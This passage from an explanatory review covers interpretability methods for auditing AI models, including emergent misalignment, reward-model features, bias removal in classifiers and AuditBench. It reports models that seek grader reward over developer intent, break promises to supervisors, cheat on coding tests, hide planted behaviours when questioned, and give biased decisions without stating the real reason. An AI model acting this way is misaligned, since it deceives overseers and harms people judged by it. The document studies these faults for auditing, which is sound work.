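Mini and colleagues knew about the fault from the start, yet the 11 channels they identified track the cheese, which is the intended goal. An auditor who found these channels in an unfamiliar network, and saw that editing them redirects the mouse, might well conclude that the network had learned to seek cheese and was safe to use.

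### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

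The team at OpenAI looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

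The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature's activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models the team examined from all the aligned ones.

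Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad advice in the fine-tuning data, but also the other things that character would say. A rough analogy is a reader guessing whether a text's author is a careful adviser or a villain. The odds start at 999 to 1 for the adviser, and the villain is 50 times as likely as the adviser to give each piece of bad advice. After two pieces, the odds are about 5 to 2 for the villain, so the reader should expect villainous statements on other subjects too.

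Other work supports and extends this account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in the misaligned models, and that reactivating them restores good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found both kinds of change in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

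A persona is better described as a summary of behaviour than as an objective. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, but this doesn't show that the model is trying to achieve anything. The summary is also incomplete. Raising this feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while raising a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour.

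Wang and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that this made the task easier. They had prompts that brought out the behaviour, and the short, narrow fine-tuning had probably changed little else so noticeably. But two of their results bear on faults that nobody has noticed yet:

- The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This would have been a useful early warning, although the team had chosen the feature by studying models that it already knew to be misaligned.
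- When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor who read 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. To confirm the suspicion by steering, the auditor would still have needed some idea of which behaviour to test.

### Tracing a bad answer to a feature

A feature that becomes much more active after fine-tuning need not cause the misbehaviour. Comparing activity also requires a similar model without the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore use pairs of answers, one bad and one acceptable, that the same model gave to the same prompt. For each answer, they estimate how much a feature contributed at each token of the prompt:

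δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g shows how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation extends 3 units further along d than average, δ is 0.6. Setting the feature back to its average would then raise the loss by roughly 0.6 and make the answer about 45% less likely. If the same feature has a δ of 0.1 for the acceptable answer, the difference is 0.5. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the prompt and over many pairs, then steer with the 100 features that score highest.

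They tried this with 35 pairs of answers on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the 100 features could change the behaviour than when they selected features by the change in activity.

The same feature came first in both cases. Raising it in a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement with users by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the feature "provocative" because it is most active on heated political argument and steering with it makes answers aggressive and extreme.

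This feature looks even less like an objective than the personas do. It promotes both pleasing users and harming them, although a model that wanted to please users would have very different aims from one that wanted to harm them. The feature seems to represent a manner of speaking shared by both behaviours. Finding it could help a developer repair the models, but an auditor could not tell from it which fault a model had. The method also requires someone to sort answers into bad and acceptable ones first, so it explains a fault that people have already recognised.

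### What a reward model rewards

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's answers. Researchers can split the reward model into features to study the training objective, rather than the objective the assistant learns. This could show that developers are about to reward the wrong thing.

This is easier than splitting most networks because the last step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum. If h is its final activation, the score is

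R = w · h + b

An autoencoder that rewrites h as a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ also splits the score into a sum:

R ≈ b + (w · d₁)f₁ + (w · d₂)f₂ + …

Suppose the company with the help-desk assistant trains a reward model using records of which replies ended the correspondence. In one reply, a feature for "offers a solution" has strength 2 and weight 0.5, and a feature for "asks for another form" has strength 3 and weight 0.4. Multiplying strength by weight gives contributions to the reward of 1.0 and 1.2, so the manager can see that asking for another form raised the reward more than offering a solution did.

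*IR³* (2026) uses this kind of scorecard to look for reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean up data on which answers people prefer.

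The resulting features are not always informative. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), differences in activity between two classes of examples were modest and spread over many features. The researchers interpreted two features. One responded to mathematical symbols, and the other responded to words such as "think" and "must" but also to common function words. The researchers do not claim that either feature causes the model to reason.

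Unlike the others, *IR³* first has to reconstruct the reward function, which it does by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from behaviour. The features of the reconstructed function therefore summarise behaviour, and several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a CoinRun agent's runs through ordinary levels fit a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end equally well.

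Even a perfect understanding of a reward model would not reveal which objective an agent trained with it had learned. CoinRun rewards only collecting coins, but the agent still learned to run to the end of the level.

### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn to aim at whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published a way to tell the two kinds of model apart, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call the tendency reward-seeking and define it as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

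They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the same style when the developer prefers it)

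Changing only the model's belief about what the grader wants would not be enough, because the model might infer that its users want the same thing and write that way to please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, an accompanying paper, gives the details.

The researchers applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could complete its task only by using it:

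| Snapshot | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test about falsifying records showed a similar pattern.

The method also worked fairly well on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please the grader, the user or the developer. It did less well on three other sets of tasks for the model that had learned to please users. Training an open model to cheat on coding tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and the invented documents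 may have changed the models in unintended ways.

A decomposition should be able to explain the difference between the two o3 snapshots. Both read documents with the same claims, so the late one may connect its beliefs about the grader more strongly to its actions. If researchers found that connection and weakened it, the gap between 87% and 9% should shrink without any loss of coding ability. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reports that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which hints that this could work.

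Examining a model's parts might also show why it seeks the grader's approval, which the behavioural test cannot. A model might want approval for its own sake, or seek it so that training leaves some other aim intact. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but the second model has no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader loses its power over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks. Finding a feature for "the grader" would not distinguish these motives, because researchers would still have to find out what the model uses that feature for.

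### Predicting what happens when objectives conflict

None of these studies used the parts alone to predict which of two objectives a model would follow when the two conflicted. Blind predictions, which could settle which decompositions are good, could also test this, and CoinRun would be a good place to try them. Researchers could train a series of agents, placing the coin at random in 0% of the training levels for some agents, 2% for others, and more for the rest. They would keep only agents that do about equally well on ordinary levels. Analysts would get each agent's weights and some ordinary levels, but no levels with randomly placed coins, and would predict how often each agent would collect the coin in those levels. To show that the parts helped, they would have to predict better than people who had only watched the agents play.

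The test should include agents that really do seek the coin, because otherwise analysts could do well by always predicting a wrong objective. Analysts should also have to predict particular choices. In the maze, for instance, predictions of the mouse's route based on the parts would need to be right more than 82.4% of the time, which is the accuracy of predictions based on the three distances.

The same test is possible with language models. Before anyone fine-tuned the two o3 snapshots on the invented documents, analysts could receive them without knowing which is which and predict how often each would break its promise under each belief. Audits of models with planted objectives come close to this test, except that nobody chose what o3 learned.

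Analysts with access to the network's parts could create a conflict inside it, which people who only watch its behavior cannot do. For example, they could suppress the coin feature while leaving the wall feature active, even though the two always occur together in the levels they have. The later layers would then receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and might respond to it differently than to a real level with a moved coin. Moving the coin afterwards would show whether the analysts had found the agent's objective or had only produced a strange reaction to an unfamiliar input.

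## Whether the parts reveal biases taken from the training data

A hidden bias should be easier to find than a wrong objective. An objective may be spread over many behaviors, but a bias usually depends on a cue in the input, such as a word or a patch of an image. A network must detect a cue to use it, so researchers can look for whatever detects it. They have found many biases this way, but removing them and deciding which cues count as biases have been harder.

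### A photographer's tag and a doctor's ruler

A well-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older method called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very well on the test set. To see what each relied on, the researchers used a technique that works backwards from the output and divides the score among the pixels:

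R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for "horse" and R_p is the share that comes from pixel p. The shares form a heatmap when displayed as a picture. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The other classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test set came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not lower the classifier's test score.

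The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps automatically. For horses, they found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles. The same method exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking its heatmaps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other images. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes.

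A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced one prediction, rather than taking the model apart. This works well for a tag, which is in a particular place in the image, but less well for a cue like redness, because highlighting a patch of skin doesn't show whether its colour or its texture mattered.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) look at neurons instead. For each neuron, their software collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. A second model, which can compare images with text, then gives the neuron a position in a shared space of images and words. An auditor can type "ruler" and get the neurons closest to that word, along with how much each one contributes to a decision. The auditor can also list the cues that a model should and shouldn't use, then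 examine any important neuron that matches neither list.

In a general image classifier, this revealed neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people that contributed to the answer "ox", presumably because many of the training pictures showed farmers ploughing. The researchers then generated pictures without oxen. The classifier could clearly tell a picture from one of an ox when it contained only a palm tree, only a cart or only a person. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time. Someone who tested one cue at a time could easily have missed the combined effect.

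Dreyer and colleagues also audited a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They found neurons for several signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. They also found neurons for red skin and blue plasters, which counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and for rulers, which counted slightly more towards melanoma.

They tried two repairs. The first removed the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that matched unwanted cues. The second retrained the network on data without the affected pictures, while pasting rulers, plasters and red tints onto random examples. Both slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures, but only retraining greatly reduced sensitivity to the cues. The network with the missing neurons was still highly sensitive to them, and adding a red tint to harmless lesions still lowered its accuracy on those lesions by more than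 20%.

The drop is also surprising, because if red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should help the network get harmless lesions right. Perhaps the tint also changes the colour of the lesion itself. Whatever the reason, redness could evidently affect the answer through more than the 40 neurons.

### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

Dreyer and colleagues could retrain the melanoma network because they could make pictures in which the cue and the diagnosis didn't go together. Developers don't always have such data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues studied an extreme case by training a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would get a perfect score.

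Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the language model, find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This produced a circuit of 67 features.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
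3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies, to repair any damage.

For the first step, they define the effect of a feature on one biography as

effect = m(with the feature set to zero) − m(unchanged)

where m is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. If removing a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients.

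They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Let G be the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, meaning "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignores gender should have a G of about 50. Because the four groups are equal in size, the classifier's accuracy on male professors and female nurses is 2G − 100 percentage points higher than on the other two groups.

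| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender (G) | Advantage of typical groups, in points | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 74.8 | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 8.0 | 76.0% |
| With further training as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 4.0 | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | −1.2 | 91.9% |

The classifier in the last row learned from labelled examples of male nurses and female professors. The edited classifier matched its overall accuracy without such examples, though it still depended slightly on gender. The further training reduced this dependence, although it could have brought the bias back, since gender still predicted every label in the training data.

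SHIFT needs components that people can judge. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which 55 neurons to remove, the classifier got only 75.5% of professions right. If Cammarata is right, the neurons of newer and larger models may be easier to judge.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unintended cue in advance. The procedure does not require that knowledge, but the people who judged the features had built the task around gender, so they knew what to expect. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of features. The experiment shows that SHIFT can remove a bias once someone recognises its features, but it is weaker evidence that a person would recognise a bias they had never thought of.

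### Race and gender in hiring

Companies already use general-purpose language models to screen job applicants. Earlier studies had found that a model stops discriminating if the prompt tells it to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions often fail when the prompt is realistic. They gave models real CVs, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias.

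When the prompt contained little other information, the gaps between groups were small. After the researchers added either details about the company (its name, the job's location and text from its careers page) or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from one company's page. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both leading models at the time.

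The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 CVs, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender as a reason. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing two decades of experience, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly for its outdated format.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They ran each model on invented hiring decisions and similar cases, and calculated its average activation for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1 for race, and another for gender. They then changed every activation v to

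v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 3, so that b is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.7. After the edit, every activation has the same position along u, so this direction no longer distinguishes the candidates. The researchers did this at every layer and for every token.

The gaps fell to 2.5 points or less, and usually to under 1. The edit also worked on a cue that the researchers had not used to find the directions. They removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly eliminated this gap too, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

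The edit also made one model, Gemma 3 12B, more lenient in general. In the realistic prompts, the share of all candidates it accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. But if two equally large groups have a gap of 12 points, raising the lower group to the level of the higher one raises the average by only 6 points, so the correction can't account for the full rise of 13.5. Either the direction represented something besides race and gender, or the edit disturbed the model in some other way.

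Like the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method needs a concept that someone has already named, and it does not decompose the model. Karvonen and Marks also tried sparse autoencoders, to check whether a model that seemed fair in simple tests already contained signs of the bias it would show in realistic ones. Models with more race and gender features among their most influential features seemed to become more biased in the realistic tests. But Karvonen and Marks tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, and the approach did not reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail, so they drew no firm conclusion.

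### Race in medical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They first had to replace many of the features' labels. One feature's public label was about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes the feature responded to heart valve replacement.

They then looked for the features that best predicted from discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients in the United States, including high blood pressure in pregnancy. In the smaller model, it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison, an association the autoencoder had not been specifically trained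 to find.

To see whether the feature affects what the models write, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by at most 9 points. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations. The result is disturbing, but race alone may not explain it. The feature also responds to fights with the police, so strengthening it might suggest violence directly.

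Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

On the realistic tasks, however, removing race features did little to reduce bias. The models read a real patient's notes, with "African-American" or "white" added, and judged whether the patient might have a particular condition. In another task, they decided whether a patient should get pain medication. Changing the stated race changed how strongly the models preferred "yes" over "no" in all five combinations of task and model. Ahsan and Wallace removed seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one, which made no difference to this racial gap in three of the five cases and reduced it slightly in the other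 two. Removing race features from five layers at once did no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth.

So instructions failed in hiring but mostly worked in medicine, while editing activations worked in hiring but mostly failed in medicine. The difference in editing results may be due to the methods. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer using a direction calculated from labelled groups, which captures whatever distinguishes the groups on average, while Ahsan and Wallace removed only what the autoencoder had separated out under a racial label. Ahsan and Wallace suggest another reason, that race may be mixed with medical concepts throughout the model in complex cases. Neither explanation is certain, because the two studies also used different models and tasks. A fair comparison would apply both edits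 to the same model and notes.

### Finding the imbalance before training

Developers can also decompose the training data, before any model has learned from it. To train an assistant, they often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for patterns in these choices in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). They used a standard text model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair of answers. A language model described each feature, for example as "uses emojis".

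Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, which is positive if answer A has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. The function σ turns any number into a probability. People often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, any feature common in long answers would look popular.

On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, the strongest effect was a dislike of refusals. Answers that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often, and the answers people preferred instead often contained unsafe material. In another dataset, people preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

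Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, and its accuracy in other areas did not noticeably change. Fixing the data also avoids having to find every part of a trained network that learned from it.

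The features capture about two thirds of what a reward model trained on the same data can predict about people's choices, so many smaller patterns remain unexplained. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, the method will tend to find common patterns and miss rare ones. The letting agency's forty tenants from one district might never have a feature of their own. The features are correlated with people's choices but may not be the reasons for them. Movva and colleagues point out, however, that a model can learn a pattern either way.

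### Which cues count as biases

None of these methods can determine whether a model should use a cue. The feature that Ahsan and Wallace found responds both to high blood pressure in pregnancy and to prison. Both associations come from the data, and the autoencoder represents them in the same way. A doctor might accept the first as medical knowledge and reject the second, but the reason for doing so is not in the model. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma also summarized its data accurately, but it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit.

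Whether a part reveals a bias can also depend on the task. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron for people with dark skin in their image classifier. A network that recognises people has to recognise people of every skin colour, so the neuron is not a problem in itself. But it also contributed to the answer "steel drum", which may be a sign of unfairness. In the hiring study, the two CVs were identical, so any difference in interview rates was unjustified. Ahsan and Wallace want a medical model to ignore race only when it is irrelevant, which someone has to judge. They do not want to make the model's answers equally common for every race, because that could mean ignoring real differences in patients' health.

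Even an accurate description of a cue can mislead the person who judges it. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the people who chose the answers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The preference was reasonable in those conversations, but it would become a bias if a reward model learned to mark down sustainability even when the user had asked about it.

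### Cues that stand in for others

A cue that looks harmless, such as a college on a CV or a diagnosis in a medical note, can still carry information about race or gender. Ahsan and Wallace worry that interpreting the features saves auditors little work if they must then work out whether each medical concept is a proxy for race.

Testers could find out by giving each CV in the hiring study every combination of name and college. If graduates of Howard had an advantage over graduates of Georgetown only when nothing else on the CV indicated race, the model would probably be treating the college as a sign of race. If they had the same advantage whatever the name, the model might be responding to something else about the college, such as its reputation. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race. Their best evidence that the model was responding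 to race is that the edit for race and gender, which was derived from other data, reduced the gap.

Substitutes also make biases hard to remove. Suppose the letting agency's network subtracts one point if an applicant comes from the district and another if the applicant worked for the employer that closed, and that nine in ten applicants from the district worked for that employer. These applicants lose two points, and removing the component for the district halves their penalty. But if the agency then trains the network further on its old records, the network can regain most of its lost accuracy by subtracting two points for having worked for the employer. These applicants would then lose two points again.

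The melanoma network was still sensitive to red skin after losing its neurons for redness, which shows that substitutes can matter even without further training. SHIFT did better, perhaps because it removed features from many places in the model, while Dreyer and colleagues removed neurons from only one layer. Gender may also have been easier to isolate in short biographies than redness was in photographs of skin.

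Some biases may not correspond to any component that a reviewer could flag. The small language model seems to write "his" by default unless something signals a woman, and this doesn't require a male feature. A reviewer checking each active feature would find the female signal, but removing it would make the bias worse.

### What would show that a bias is gone

The absence of a suspicious component is not enough to show that a network is unbiased, because the network may use a substitute. It would be more convincing if the model's decisions stayed the same when testers changed only the cue, in prompts as detailed as real ones. The detail matters because the hiring models would have passed such a test with simple prompts.

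Testers also need enough pairs. Suppose they submit 1,000 CVs, once with a Black name and once with a white name, and the decision differs for 60 of them, with the model interviewing only the Black candidate in 35 cases and only the white one in 25. The gap in interview rates is (35 − 25) / 1,000, or 1 percentage point. Its standard error is about √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5. The result is compatible with either no bias or a gap of 2 points. With 10,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.5 to 1.5, which would show that a small bias remains.

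Even a gap of zero would not show that the name had no effect. If changing the name switched 30 decisions in favour of each group, the rates would be equal, but 6% of the decisions would still have changed. Some of these changes might have nothing to do with race, because models can react to any change of wording. Testers could measure this by replacing one white name with another and counting how many decisions change.

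They should then try substitutes that were not used in the repair, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges. For the letting agency, these might include the employer's name, the local school and the first digits of a phone number. They should report results for the worst-affected group as well as the average. After step 3 of SHIFT, the classifier got 88.5% of professions right overall but only 76% in its worst group.

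Decomposition can suggest which substitutes to try. Auditors could decompose the repaired model again and look for features that both predict the sensitive attribute and affect the decision. Several random starts would be preferable, since each run finds somewhat different features.

Finally, a repair should survive further training. If the agency adds this year's records to the old ones and retrains the network, the data will still include the bad winter, and the network could learn to mark down the district again. The agency would need to correct the records or repeat the tests each time it retrains.

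## Whether decomposition finds faults that other methods miss

In most of the successful cases, from the mouse in the maze to the biased hiring models, researchers knew about the fault before they looked inside. Taking a model apart is a lot of work, which is hard to justify in an audit unless it reveals faults that an auditor could not find more easily, for instance by talking to the model. Several groups have tested whether it does by giving auditors the same models with different tools and counting how often they work out what is wrong.

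### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, fine-tuned 56 copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some slant policy discussions towards Russia's interests, and some give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that show it, and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked, some more thoroughly than others.

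The auditor was an agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 runs per model with each tool, or 896 in all.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 fragments of ordinary text at once, and the target continued them outside its role as an assistant. Two similar tools had the target write the user's messages (53.2%) or continue replies that the helper had started (51.6%). Most of the improvement came from the helper. When the agent wrote its own inputs, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs with the same three techniques, no better than with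 chat alone.

Five other tools examined the target's internals. Two used steering, a third listed the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found, and a fourth, the logit lens, showed which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The fifth was an activation oracle, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes as a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions in plain language about the original model's activations.

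On average, the internal tools helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the lighter training against confessing, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models with the same lighter training that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the more thorough training. On the models that the internal tools helped with, the agent still did far better with the text-completion tool, at 86.6%.

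SAEs gave little benefit in any class, but they helped with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. On one model with this bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias showed. Advocates hope a list of features will work this way, by suggesting a subject the auditor had not considered. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

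No internal tool helped the agent find the favouritism in the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. But when the model wrote the user's messages, its invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

### Why useful evidence did not help

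Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering the target model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone. The agent also did slightly worse when it could read summaries of the target's conversations with Petri, another auditing program. After reading them, it questioned the target only about a third as often.

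The agent did not always reach the right hypothesis, even when it had relevant evidence. One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An auditor who already suspected cheating would recognise these as a clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

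A better auditor might have made better use of the same features. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better auditor would probably also get more out of the prompting tools, so it is hard to say whether the tools would rank differently.

### What the planted behaviours leave untested

AuditBench tested only one way of using an SAE. The tool always showed features from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not ask for features from its own conversations. If a model slants its advice only when the subject is Russia, the relevant features may never become active on those prompts. An auditor who could examine the features behind one suspicious answer might have learned more. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for anything the fine-tuning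 added.

In another respect, the test was too easy for internal tools, because narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces that look out of place. For example, if a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, its activations may represent the moon when nothing in the prompt mentions it. An auditor can look for these anomalies without knowing the secret. Faults that arise in ordinary training may not leave such traces.

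In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on prompts that were mostly from real users, had another model pick out odd responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

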